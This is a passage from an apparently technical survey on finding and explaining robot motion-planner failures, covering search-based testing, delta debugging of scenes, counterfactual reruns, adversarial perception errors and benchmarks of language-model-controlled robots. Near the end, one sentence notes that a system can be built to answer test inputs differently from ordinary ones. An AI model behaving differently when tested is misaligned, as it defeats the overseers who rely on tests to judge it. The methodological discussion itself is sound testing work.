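They also investigated why the robot tended to turn left. With a simulated box 2.5 m ahead, they generated 100 counterfactual inputs that would make it turn right. All 100 had obstacles only on the left. The network's choice therefore depended on free space on the left, and turning left was its default. Together, the counterfactuals showed which part of the input mattered without giving any part a score.

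The method is limited when a robot is already stuck, because neither version can simply remove an obstacle from the laser readings. The simpler version keeps whichever is nearer along each beam, the real object or the imaginary one, so it can only add obstacles. The other version lets an imaginary object replace a real one even if the imaginary one is further away, so it can make a chair disappear, but only by putting something else behind it.

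In the last real-world test, Remman and Lekkas tried to make the robot crash. They placed a large box in front of it, which made it reverse, and looked for counterfactuals in which it would drive forward. Surprisingly, one had more obstacles in front. When they added a smaller box, the robot moved forward at first, then edged back and forth, turned right and drove around both boxes. The counterfactual had predicted the first movement but not the outcome.

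## How are failures found and reduced to the conditions that produce them?

Remman and Lekkas tried to make their robot crash, which counts as testing because no crash had happened yet. A tester starts with a planner that seems to work and looks for a scene in which it fails. Someone explaining a failure already has such a scene and wants to know which parts of it mattered.

The same search can do both jobs. In the two-route room, the search for an explanation started from a blocked room and looked for the smallest change that opened a path. A tester could start with both gaps a metre wide and minimise

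d(e, e₀) + λs(e),

which penalises success instead of failure. For the robot that is 0.60 m wide, the answer is to narrow both gaps by just over 0.40 m, provided λ is large enough.

### Searching for scenes that defeat the planner

Testers usually want to find any realistic scene that makes the planner fail, and to find it quickly, even if it isn't the smallest change that would cause a failure. In search-based testing, an engineer describes the scene with numbers, such as the positions and sizes of obstacles, and chooses a score that measures how close the planner came to failing. An optimiser then changes the numbers to move the score towards failure.

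The success flag is again a poor guide for the search, because it records a near miss and a safe run the same way. The robot's smallest distance from an obstacle is more useful. If one run passes the glass door at 15 cm and another at 40 cm, both succeed, but the first is closer to failure, so the optimiser builds on that scene.

Baughan, Hatch and colleagues (2021), in *Search-Based Test Generation for Robotic Motion Planning Algorithms*, tested A* in 30 cm square scenes with two rectangular obstacles. They used the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES to change the obstacles, start and goal so that A* would expand more nodes, meaning it explored more robot positions. They ran the search on one correct version of the planner and five with deliberate bugs. For each bug, they wrote a check that would reveal it, such as whether the planner was still running after 15 seconds.

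CMA-ES and random testing both classified every version correctly in all five trials. Random testing was faster on the correct version, taking about 170 seconds compared with 271 for CMA-ES. Two doctoral students who tested the planners by hand were slower than both methods and missed one bug in one of two attempts.

The optimiser, CMA-ES, had little chance to help because most of the bugs appeared in its first round. The score, A*'s node count, was also a poor guide. CMA-ES mainly moved the start and goal further apart and cleared obstacles out of the way, which made the search longer but the scene no trickier. An outsider couldn't count A*'s nodes, and the obvious substitute, planning time, would probably favour the same changes.

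A guided search can do better than random testing when failures occupy a small region and the score used to guide the search directs it there. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) tests robots whose tool has to pivot about a fixed point, as in keyhole surgery. A genetic algorithm concentrated its tests near the motor limits that trigger a known defect. This exposed a difference between two versions of the controller that the overall results of random testing had obscured.

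On a second robot arm, the same researchers compared random tests with a grid that had one test in every cell. Random testing found slightly more failures, mostly cases where the robot violated the task's constraints rather than cases where the planner returned no path. Random tests could fall anywhere between the grid's fixed test points.

In *Fuzzing Mobile Robot Environments for Fast Automated Crash Detection*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2021) adapted fuzzing, a software-testing technique that generates inputs automatically, to mobile robots. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) extends a search for difficult obstacle layouts from drones to four-legged robots and builds it into a company's testing process.

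### Splitting a failing scene

A scene that defeats the planner may contain dozens of objects that had nothing to do with the failure. Software engineers have the same problem when a long input file crashes a program, and they use a method called delta debugging to shrink the file. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* gives its rules. For a room full of objects, they work like this:

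1. Split the objects into two groups and run the planner with only one group in the room. If it still fails, keep that group, discard the rest and start again.
2. If the planner succeeds with each group on its own, leave out one group at a time. If it still fails without a group, discard that group.
3. If neither step removes anything, split the objects into twice as many groups and repeat. Stop when every group is a single object and none can go.

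Suppose a room has eight objects, and object 6 alone blocks the only route.

| Objects in the room | Planner | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | succeeds | tries the other half |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | fails | discards 1 to 4 |
| 5, 6 | fails | discards 7 and 8 |
| 5 | succeeds | tries the other object |
| 6 | fails | stops |

Splitting isolates the object in five runs, while removing each of the eight objects in turn would take eight. The difference grows with the number of objects. With 1,024 objects, splitting needs at most 20 runs instead of 1,024.

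Now suppose the room has two routes, and object 3 blocks one while object 6 blocks the other. The planner fails only if both objects are present. Neither half of the room contains both, and nor does any of the four pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), so the planner succeeds in the first six runs. In the seventh, the engineer leaves out only objects 1 and 2, and the planner still fails. It also fails when 7 and 8 are left out, and the engineer can then discard 4 and 5 one at a time. Isolating objects 3 and 6 takes 16 runs, not counting repeats of earlier ones. Removing one object at a time from the full room would have been quicker here, because the planner succeeds as soon as either 3 or 6 is gone.

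The result can mislead when either of two objects is enough to cause the failure. Suppose objects 3 and 6 each block the only route. The planner fails with only the first four objects in the room, so the engineer discards object 6 with the rest of its half, and the search ends with object 3. Object 3 does block the route by itself, but removing it from the real room won't stop the planner from failing, because object 6 is still in the way.

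Delta debugging finds a set of objects that is enough to produce the failure, while the counterfactual search finds a change that is enough to prevent it. An engineer who wants a repair should therefore remove the reported objects from the full scene and run the planner again to see whether it still fails.

### Reducing a robot's surroundings

Von Stein and Elbaum (2021), in *Automated Environment Reduction for Debugging Robotic Systems*, applied delta debugging to a robot's environment. They look for a reduced environment E′ that still produces the original failure f and from which no single object can go:

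test(E′) = f, and test(E′ − e) ≠ f for every object e in E′.

They call such an environment 1-minimal. Like a set of dropped constraints that can't be reduced any further, it isn't necessarily the smallest.

Unlike ordinary delta debugging, the method groups objects that are close to each other or that the robot first sensed at around the same time. It then tries the groups in order of their distance from the place where the robot failed, or from the robot's whole path. Because the robot can fail in a new way once some objects are removed, the program checks whether its final position and time of failure match those of the original failure.

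Von Stein and Elbaum tested three combinations of grouping and ordering on a simulated Husky, a four-wheeled ground vehicle, in three scenarios. In the first, the robot gets stuck in a ditch 1 m wide and 2 m deep. In the second, it has to drive through a pile of boards and gets caught on a hidden cinder block. In the third, patches of ground with very different friction throw it off course, and it gets stuck between construction barrels.

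| Scenario | Objects at the start | Reduction, worst to best | Time for the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditch | 43 | 84% to 95% | 108 minutes |
| Rubble | 36 | 78% to 89% | 231 minutes |
| Friction | 25 | 44% to 76% | 183 minutes |

According to the paper's abstract, reductions of over 95% are achievable within two hours. That describes the best of nine results, which left about two of the ditch scenario's 43 objects. The average reduction was 78%, and no other combination finished within two hours. The slowest, in the friction scenario, took more than 18 hours and removed less than half of the objects. It tried the objects nearest the final jam first, although the trouble had begun earlier, on the patches of ground.

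The order also affected what remained. In the ditch scenario, the most successful combination kept the ground on the far side of the ditch, while the other two discarded it because that ground's centre was far from where the robot got stuck. An engineer would have seen a different explanation of the same failure depending on the combination they chose.

These were failures of the whole robot. In the ditch scenario, the robot navigated without a camera or laser scanner, and in the friction scenario, its control software couldn't line the robot up with the opening. The reduced scene shows which surroundings produce the failure but not which part of the software causes it.

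### When the same scene doesn't always fail

Each decision to discard a group of objects relies on a test run, and robots in simulators don't always behave the same way twice. If a run doesn't reproduce the failure, von Stein and Elbaum repeat it three times before concluding that the discarded objects were needed to produce the failure. When a failure occurs in only a third of runs, three repeats will miss it about 30% of the time, and the program then keeps objects it could have removed.

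In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) replace the single verdict with a statistical comparison. Their program runs a reduced test repeatedly and checks whether it produces the same type of failure as the original, with a similar distribution of results. Repeating runs for every candidate would take too long, so a faster version explores reductions provisionally and repeats runs only to confirm one. They tested it on software that assigns lifts to passengers and on a small rover controlled by a neural network. They shortened the sequence of events leading to the failure, for example by cutting a long drive to the stretch where the rover leaves its lane.

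The reduced tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing events that added randomness without contributing to the failure. Selection may also account for some of the improvement, since a reduced test is kept only if it fails often enough. Either way, a shorter, more reliable test is useful to an engineer who has to study the failure.

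### Could the planner have avoided the crash?

A tester who can change everything in a scene can always cause a collision, for example by making another car swerve into the robot at the last moment. No planner could have prevented such a crash, so engineers learn nothing about the planner from it. Before calling a crash a planner defect, an engineer needs evidence that a different decision would have helped.

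*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) tests this by rewinding the simulation. The planner was based on the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for adjusting a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. It drove straight across a junction with two other cars, which were controlled by 50 learned policies chosen to behave as differently as possible. Each policy was run from 300 starting arrangements, giving 15,000 simulations for each of two traffic scenes.

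After a collision, the program goes back 2 seconds, an interval the researchers based on human reaction times. It then tries twice to avoid the crash, and the other cars react afresh each time instead of replaying their recorded movements.

The first attempt keeps the planner but changes three numerical settings that control how the car brakes and how wide an area it watches. A general-purpose optimiser tries 100 combinations of these settings. If any combination avoids the collision, the failure is classed as "planner-specific avoidable".

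If none does, a separate safety policy takes over. At every step, it considers 30 random actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated chance of a crash. A collision that only this policy avoids is classified as "generic avoidable", which suggests that the planner's design is too limited and that adjusting its settings may not be enough. The program classifies the rest as unavoidable.

| Traffic scene | Collisions | Avoided with other settings | Avoided only by the safety policy | Unavoidable |
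|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across the planner's path | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

About a quarter of the 388 collisions were unavoidable by this test. These included a cluster in which another car left its course and drove straight at the tested car. An engineer who counted every collision as a defect would have wasted time on the unavoidable ones.

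The word "unavoidable" is stronger than the evidence, though. It means that 100 combinations of settings and one safety policy all failed to prevent the crash in the last 2 seconds. The simulated car has a top speed of 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs the whole 2 seconds to stop from full speed. If the planner's mistake was to enter the junction 5 seconds earlier instead of waiting, the test may still label the crash unavoidable.

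An avoidable crash isn't automatically a defect either. In one case, the car ahead stopped suddenly on a bend. The tested car braked, then accelerated again and hit it, because the planner checked too narrow an area. A wider area should have prevented this collision, but Nishiyama and colleagues warn that it could change how the car drives elsewhere. An engineer would have to rerun the other tests with the wider area before recommending it.

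*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses a separate search planner for a similar purpose. This planner searches in the simulator for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If it succeeds on a task where the tested system failed, the task was possible. If it finds nothing, the task may still be possible, because the search only goes to a limited depth.

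### Failures that disappear when the input changes slightly

Testers can also leave the scene alone and change what the planner is told about it. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for mistakes by a car's perception system that seem minor but make the planner crash. Let y be the true positions of the other cars over time and ŷ the positions the planner receives. A perception score m(ŷ, y) rates how accurate those positions are, and r is a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest car, that falls below zero when the planner breaks a driving rule. The search tries to

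maximise m(ŷ, y) subject to r < 0.

The program needs only query access. It starts with a large error, hiding one car from the planner for the whole drive, and checks whether this causes a collision. If it does, the program uses repeated halving to find the shortest period of invisibility that still causes one. A random search then makes the car visible again for part of that period, adds small errors in its position and direction, and keeps each change that raises the perception score and still leads to a collision.

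Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in five scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA. In a left turn, their search found a collision in which one detection was missed and the other 389 were correct, with an average position error of 6 cm. Most of the errors they found had better perception scores than 99% of a real detector's results on recorded driving data.

The researchers had adjusted the system beforehand so that it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical perception errors per scenario. A hundred samples without a collision can rule out a collision rate above about 3%, but they give little evidence about rarer failures.

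Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes of increasing size to the errors they had found, to see how many inputs near each failure were also dangerous. The share of altered errors that still caused a crash fell quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. The failures were therefore relatively isolated, with many harmless inputs of similar quality nearby.

Whether a failure is isolated or persists across similar scenes matters for explanation as well as testing. When a cabinet blocks a route, moving it by 1 cm rarely makes a difference, so "the cabinet is in the way" describes a range of scenes. For an isolated failure, almost any small change to the input prevents the crash. A counterfactual such as "the planner would have succeeded if the car had appeared 5 cm further left" may be true, but 5 cm to the right might have worked too. The engineer learns more from how the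 planner reached its decision. Some of the errors, for example, shifted a car's apparent position several times in succession, which misled the tracking software.

Isolated failures also aren't safe to ignore. Any one isolated input is very unlikely to occur, but nobody knows how many there are. A million of them, each with a probability of one in a billion, would have a total probability of one in a thousand. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that they can't show whether the total probability exceeds a given safety limit.

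### Failures that persist nearby

Some planners choose actions using a world model, a learned program that predicts the result of each possible action. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) search for ordinary situations in which these predictions go badly wrong. They change only what the environment normally allows, such as an object's starting position, and don't tamper with the camera images.

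BasinLens combines a statistical model, which suggests promising starting arrangements from anywhere in a library, with a local search that changes one coordinate of the worst cases found so far. Its main test is PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block to a goal. In one library of 12,016 valid starting arrangements, where each search could try 64, BasinLens found an error above a chosen threshold in 54.7% of searches, compared with 40.6% for the statistical model alone and 10.9% for random search. The difference between BasinLens and the statistical model alone at this threshold could be due to chance. On Atari games, random search or a standard statistical search did best, so the advantage depends on the task.

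Shi and colleagues repeat the selected cases with new random seeds after the search to check that they weren't just bad luck. In a smaller library, the failures were repeatable, but the average error on the new seeds was only modestly higher than for the ordinary starting arrangement (1.311 compared with 1.186).

They also tested the neighbourhoods of the eight worst cases in another library by moving one coordinate at a time by one grid step, roughly 100 pixels. The average error in these neighbourhoods was 1.252, about twice the 0.608 around middling cases and the 0.546 around random ones. Unlike the perception errors that Sadeghi and colleagues found, these failures extended over a region. An engineer can describe such a region by where the agent and the block start, and can collect more training data there.

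One example shows how a bad prediction could affect a plan. With the block and the goal in the same places, moving only the agent's starting point changed the predicted outcome. The model predicted that the block would end slightly closer to the goal than it began when the agent started at one point, and 11% further away when the agent started at the other.

A planner compares the predicted results of several actions, so a wrong prediction matters only if it changes which action looks best. If the model underestimates how well every action will turn out by the same amount, the planner still chooses the right one. The searches by Shi and colleagues measure prediction error, so an engineer who finds a bad case must still run the planner on it to learn whether the plan fails.

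## Did the failure come from perception, planning or control?

A run can fail because the planner made a wrong prediction, because perception gave it a wrong description of the room, or because the wheels slipped while the robot was following a good plan. Each component works on the output of the one before it, so an early error may only become visible much later. An engineer can trace the error by replacing one component's output with a correct one, running the rest again and seeing whether the failure disappears.

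### Replacing one component's output

1. The engineer records the failed run, including what each component received and returned.
2. The engineer goes back to a chosen moment and substitutes a correct output for the one the component gave.
3. Everything after that moment runs again. Later components have to react to the correction instead of repeating their recorded outputs.
4. If the robot now succeeds, the error passes the but-for test, because the failure would not have occurred without it.

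Rerunning the robot from a chosen moment requires logs detailed enough to restore that moment. It usually also requires a simulator to generate new camera images, because the recorded ones no longer match what the robot would see once it turns left instead of right. A single planning request is easier to test, because an engineer with query access can correct the map and call the planner again.

The engineer also needs a reference for what each stage should have produced. A simulator holds the true position of every object, so the engineer can check perception against it. In a real room, someone has to measure those positions. For planning, the reference is usually another planner with better information, and for control it can be a simulated robot that follows the path exactly.

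### One failure, two possible repairs

Suppose the robot is 0.60 m wide and its planner requires 0.05 m of total clearance, so it accepts only gaps at least 0.65 m wide. The only gap on the route is 0.66 m wide, but the robot's scanner measures it as 0.62 m, so the planner returns "no valid path".

| Measured gap | Clearance demanded | Width needed | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 m | 0.05 m | 0.65 m | fails |
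| 0.66 m | 0.05 m | 0.65 m | succeeds |
| 0.62 m | 0.01 m | 0.61 m | succeeds |

Either correcting the measurement or cutting the clearance to 0.01 m lets the planner find a plan. Both changes pass the but-for test, and Shapley values would split the credit equally between them, so running the planner again can't show which component was wrong.

Specifications for each component can settle which one was at fault. If the scanner's maximum error is specified as 2 cm, the 4 cm error violates the specification and perception is at fault. If the specified maximum is 5 cm, the scanner worked correctly, and so did the planner if it was specified to keep 5 cm of clearance. In that case, a requirement that the robot pass through every 0.66 m gap conflicts with the other two specifications, because such a gap can measure as little as 0.61 m, and whoever set the requirements made the mistake.

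Cutting the planner's clearance from 5 cm to 1 cm may be the easier repair, but it may also be the more dangerous one. A scanner that can read 4 cm too low may also read 4 cm too high, so a 0.58 m gap could measure 0.62 m. The planner rejects that gap with 5 cm of clearance, but with 1 cm it sends a 0.60 m robot into it. The but-for test shows only that a change would have produced a plan, not whether anyone should make the change or is legally responsible for the failure.

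### Finding the earliest error that mattered

A longer run can contain dozens of errors, many of them harmless. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanTest, a tool that automates the replacement test for simulated robots that follow written directions through a building. CanTest divides the robot's software into four capabilities and gives each its own reference.

| Capability | Reference for "correct" |
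|---|---|
| Perception | Object labels and positions from a separate image-recognition model |
| Memory | A record of those labels from earlier steps |
| Planning | A near-optimal route from an expert planner with the full map |
| Decision | The next action in the robot's own plan |

When a run fails, CanTest lists every output that deviates too far from its reference. It corrects one of them, leaves the earlier steps unchanged and lets the run continue. If the robot then reaches its goal, that error counts as a cause. If several errors qualify, CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest.

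Suppose the robot mistakes one door for another at step 3 and walks into the wrong room, and at step 9 its planner fails to turn back when it could. Correcting either error would let the robot succeed. CanTest attributes the failure to perception, which is sensible if the goal is to prevent such failures from starting, but step 9 is more informative if the goal is to help the robot recover from its mistakes.

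Chen and colleagues tested three navigation systems and checked the references by using them to repair the failures. Replacing the blamed capability's output repaired 81% to 84% of memory failures, 84% to 86% of perception failures, 86% to 90% of planning failures and 95% to 97% of decision failures. They take these rates as evidence that the references are accurate. But CanTest defines the blamed error as one whose correction turns the failure into a success, so the rates should be close to 100%. Chance differences between runs may explain part of the shortfall.

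Replacing a component's output can fix a failure even if the component used its information correctly. CanTest's expert planner has the full map. In the clearance example, such a planner would send the robot through the 0.66 m gap, so replacing the robot's plan would work. But the robot's own planner had correctly applied its rule to a wrong measurement. A fairer test would give the reference planner the same wrong measurement. If it also finds no path, the robot's planner did as well as it could with that measurement.

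Blaming the earliest error helps if the wrong measurement came at an earlier step than the bad plan. But CanTest's formula compares only time steps, so it can't separate two errors in the same step. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on expert models and that moving it from simulation to physical robots will be difficult.

### Rerunning a random planner from each step

When a planner is random, a success after a correction or a longer time limit may be due to luck, so the engineer has to compare success rates with and without the correction. If the robot succeeds in 8 of 20 uncorrected reruns and 17 of 20 corrected ones, the correction almost certainly helped. If the counts are 8 and 10, the difference could easily be luck. To detect a true rise from 40% to 50%, the engineer would need at least 200 reruns of each kind, and even then the expected difference is only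 about twice its standard error.

Corrected and uncorrected reruns have to start from the same step, because the chance of success changes during the run. Suppose uncorrected reruns from the beginning of steps 1 to 5 succeed 80%, 78%, 75%, 20% and 18% of the time. The robot lost most of its chance of success during step 3. Comparing corrected reruns from step 5 with the 80% from step 1, instead of the 18% from step 5, could make a helpful correction look harmful.

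Fixing the planner's random seed makes a rerun repeatable, but it tests the correction with only one sequence of random numbers. The planner may also use those numbers differently when given the corrected input, so a different result can still be due to chance.

Testing one correction at each of 30 steps, with 20 corrected and 20 uncorrected reruns per step, takes 1,200 runs. At a minute each, that is 20 hours.

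### Failures that need two corrections

Suppose the scanner still measures the 0.66 m gap as 0.62 m, and someone has also set the clearance to 0.08 m by mistake. The planner now requires a gap of 0.68 m. Correcting only the measurement gives 0.66 m, which is still too narrow. Correcting only the clearance, to 0.05 m, lowers the required gap to 0.65 m, but the measured gap is still 0.62 m. The planner succeeds only after both corrections.

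A test that corrects one error at a time would therefore clear both components, and CanTest's rule would find no cause at all.

As with obstacles, the remedy is to test combinations of errors. Thirty suspected errors form 435 pairs, so 20 reruns with each pair corrected would take 8,700 runs.

Combinations of changes are much easier to test when the robot's decision rules can be inspected. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* presents a program for robots controlled by behaviour trees that answers questions such as "why did the robot end the exercise instead of repeating it?". The program restores the recorded state, changes one variable in its causal model and recalculates the decision. If no single change gives the outcome the user asked about, it tries two changes at once, then three, up to a set limit.

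In a small example, one condition holds only if two others do, and both of those are false. The program reports that both would have to be true for the first to hold. The user can then ask why either was false, which traces the explanation back to earlier moments in the run.

To test the program, its developers changed one starting variable in a simulated task and checked whether the program could identify it from the resulting behaviour. The robot's behaviour was affected by 687 of 1,800 changes on randomly generated trees, and by 196 of 200 in a simulated memory exercise with a 33-node tree. The program included the altered variable among its explanations in all of these cases. In the memory exercise, it took half a second on average to answer.

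These results are less decisive than a perfect score would normally be. The program returns every explanation of the smallest size that works (about ten on average and as many as 37 in the memory exercise), so a user may still have to pick out the useful one. Each test also changed only one variable, so reversing one change was always enough, and the tests show little about failures that need two corrections. The method assumes that the tree and its surroundings behave the same way every time, so it doesn't cover random planners.

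The developers gave the same information to two language models, whose answers included the altered variable in only 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Both were small models running on a local computer, so current commercial models might do considerably better.

### Giving each module its own explainer

Doing 1,200 reruns takes too long when a person is standing beside a stopped robot. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) take a faster approach in *HEXAR*, using the information each module provides about itself. They equipped a TIAGo service robot with a task planner and four skills: navigation, speech, asking people for help and recommending pizzas. Each of the five modules has an explainer suited to it. For example, a language model reads the navigation logs, a causal model explains requests for help, and LIME identifies the ingredient that led to a pizza recommendation.

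When a user asks a question, a selector checks the robot's latest plan. If the plan is invalid, the selector calls the planner's explainer. If a skill has reported a failure, it calls that skill's explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question.

Love and colleagues created 20 situations, such as a blocked path or a robot still plugged into its charger, and recorded each with three instructions. They asked three questions about each of the 60 recordings, which produced 180 explanations from HEXAR and 180 from each of two alternatives. One alternative gave all the logs to a single language model, and the other ran all five explainers and merged their answers.

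| | HEXAR | Single language model | All explainers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the cause with no false statement | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

Merging all the answers usually kept the right cause but added wrong ones. When the robot was charging, HEXAR correctly explained that charging disables autonomous navigation. The merged answer included this but also listed the plan as a cause, although the plan was fine.

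HEXAR chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the exception, the planner had left out a trip to the living room, and the user asked why the robot hadn't gone there. No skill had reported a failure and the question was about movement, so the language model chose the navigation explainer, which couldn't answer.

More generally, the module that reports a failure may not be the one that caused it, and HEXAR doesn't replace module outputs to check. In the clearance example, navigation would report that it had found no path, although the wrong measurement came from the scanner. The 97% also may not carry over to failures with several interacting causes, because the researchers induced the failures themselves, mostly by changing one setting, placing one obstacle or inserting a faulty plan. HEXAR's answer is a good first guess that an engineer can test by replacing module outputs.

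### Closed models that see, plan and act

Some robots have no separate modules to test. In *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), commercial language models control a simulated robot in a kitchen. At each turn, the model receives three camera images and readings from the robot's body, and replies with a command, such as to move the arm or drive the base. Perception and planning both happen inside the closed model, so an investigator has no map or plan to replace.

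The ten tasks require the robot to find something out before it can finish, for example by opening drawers to look for an object or lifting mugs to read the labels underneath. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 23% of 500 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 14% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 12%.

Liu and colleagues use fixed rules to attribute the failures. For each requirement the robot left unmet, such as an object missing from the tray, they assign one label based on the first error the robot didn't repair. If the object stayed in a drawer the robot never opened, the label is "missing evidence". If the model had received the necessary information but ignored it or acted against it, the label is "wrong decision". A hand slipping off a handle is an "execution failure", and knocking over something important without putting it right is a "side effect".

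The rules need to establish what the model could have seen, so a program restores the recorded simulator states and works out which pixels in each image belonged to which object. In most tasks, an object counts as seen if at least 150 of its pixels were visible in one image and they were bright enough.

| Share of failures | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 43% | 43% | 46% |
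| Wrong decision | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| Execution failure | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Side effect | 13% | 7% | 12% |

Anyone who applies the rules to the same logs gets the same classifications, but these don't separate perception errors from planning errors. The model may misread a visible label, which counts as a wrong decision under the rules, although most people would call it a perception error.

Some of the researchers' experiments come close to a replacement test, although they didn't correct individual errors and rerun the failed attempts. In one task, the robot has to slide a chain of bolts in the right order to open a box. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 94% of attempts with the bolts in view, but in only 37% with them covered. The bolts need the same movements either way, so its failures with the cover on came mostly from failing to work out the order. GPT-6 Astra did equally well with and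 without the cover.

Testing one skill on its own can lead an engineer to blame execution too often. When the task was only to open a drawer or cabinet, the three models succeeded in 30% to 60% of tests, but during full search tasks they opened 75% to 90% of the target compartments they tried. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had already adapted to the controls by then.

In principle, an investigator could run a full replay with a closed model by restoring the simulator and the conversation, adding a sentence such as "the cup is in the left cabinet", and letting the model continue. But the 500 attempts cost $997 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $9,610 with Claude Fable 5.1, or about $2 and $19 each. At those prices, the 1,200 reruns described earlier would cost roughly $2,400 to $23,000, though reruns from later steps would be cheaper.

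### Do reviewers agree on the cause?

Many investigators watch recordings of failed runs and judge the cause themselves. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated kitchen robot whose high-level planner gives instructions to a vision-language-action model. The robot failed in 81 of 100 attempts. The reviewers ignored any error that the robot recovered from within its next three replanning attempts, and looked for the earliest unresolved error that prevented success.

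OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed causes in three independent diagnoses, and people checked them against the videos, logs and simulator data. They attributed 21% of the failures to task planning, 26% to navigation and the robot's position, and 53% to handling objects.

Three reviewers labelled 30 randomly chosen failures, and all three agreed on 26. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.86, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. That is high, but reviewers who follow the same rule can agree on an answer that a replacement test would contradict. If the reviewers also saw Codex's suggestions, these may have made their answers more similar.

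The action model succeeded in 80% of single-skill tasks, but the whole system succeeded in only 19% of longer tasks, which had between 2 and 15 subtasks. If a task had seven independent subtasks, each with an 80% chance of success, all seven would succeed only 21% of the time. The gap could therefore arise even if every failure came from the action model, so it doesn't itself show that planning or navigation was at fault.

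Changing the system provides stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues kept the action model unchanged and added planning guidance, a visual memory, and corrections to the positions of the robot's base and hand. Success rose from 19% to 47%, so many of the failures could be prevented without retraining the action model.

Their shares also differ sharply from those in RoboQuest, where execution accounted for only about a fifth of the failures. In RoboQuest, the robot has to look for hidden information, and the models and the rules for assigning blame are different. An engineer can't assume that either set of percentages applies to another robot.

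## How far can outside testing be trusted, and what does access to the inside add?

When a planner succeeds after an engineer moves a cabinet, lowers a speed limit or corrects a scanner reading, the engineer usually concludes that whatever was changed explains the earlier failure. This inference depends on five premises, and query access can check only some of them.

| Premise | What query access can check |
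|---|---|
| The rerun reproduces the original conditions, apart from X | Whether the unchanged input still fails |
| The simulator matches reality where it matters | Nothing, because somebody has to measure the real robot and room |
| The success wasn't due to chance | How often the planner succeeds with and without the change |
| No smaller or different change would have worked | Only the changes that somebody tries |
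| X figures in how the planner works | Nothing conclusive |

### Is it still the same planner?

Before changing anything, the engineer should run the planner again on the original input. If it now succeeds, either the planner makes random choices or something outside that input has changed since the failure. For example, a local planner may start from the path it found a moment earlier, and a time limit in seconds allows less searching on a busy computer. A planner that gets only 60% of a processor for 10 seconds does about as much work as it would in 6 seconds with the whole processor.

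Failures of language models on a company's servers are harder to investigate, because the company may change the model or its settings before the investigation. Suppose a model returned a bad plan in March, and in June an investigator changes one word of the request and gets a good plan. Either the new word or a new version of the model could be responsible. To find out, the investigator can alternate between the original and changed requests, sending each several times in the same session. If the original now works just as often, the word made no difference.

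An investigator can also check whether the model has changed by keeping a fixed set of old requests and their answers, and sending the requests again before each round of tests. If a new version answers 2% of requests differently, a set of 50 will reveal at least one difference about 64% of the time, and a set of 150 about 95% of the time. This assumes an unchanged model always gives the same answer to the same request. Once the company withdraws the version that failed, outsiders can't test it.

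A system can also be built to answer test inputs differently from ordinary ones, so reruns may not show how it behaves in normal use.

### When a simulator stands in for the room

An engineer may not need a simulator to test a single planning request. If the log contains the map and goal that the planner received, the engineer can edit the map, rerun the planner and see whether it would have returned a path.

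A claim about the robot needs more evidence than a claim about its planner. If the map places the cabinet up to 3 cm from its real position, the planner may accept a move of 10 cm when the real cabinet has to move 13 cm. In Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's experiments, real cubes began to fall from lower heights than simulated ones. More queries wouldn't have revealed either error, because the outputs of the planner and the learned model depend on the map or simulation they were given. With neural planners, the altered inputs used for testing can also be unrealistic.

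### What thirty failures prove

If a random planner succeeds with probability p in each run, it fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this probability is 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 30 runs, this gives about 9.5%. The last column below assumes 10 seconds a run.

| Runs without a success | Highest compatible success rate | Time |
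|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | under 2 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 3.0% | 17 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 hours 20 minutes |

From about 30 runs upwards, 3 divided by the number of runs is close enough.

The runs have to be independent. Thirty runs with the same random seed may amount to one run, and so may thirty requests to a server that returns stored answers.

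Only an infeasibility proof can show that no plan exists; even 3,000 failures can't. A planner that finds a very narrow gap once in 10,000 attempts will fail 30 times in a row 99.7% of the time.

Statistics help more when the engineer compares two inputs. Suppose the original input fails in three reruns and the changed one succeeds in three. If the change made no difference, any three of the six runs were equally likely to be the successes, and all three would be runs of the changed input one time in 20. With five failures and five successes, the chance is one in 252. A single failure followed by a single success is very weak evidence, since chance alone would put the success on the changed input half the time.

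### Other changes that would have worked

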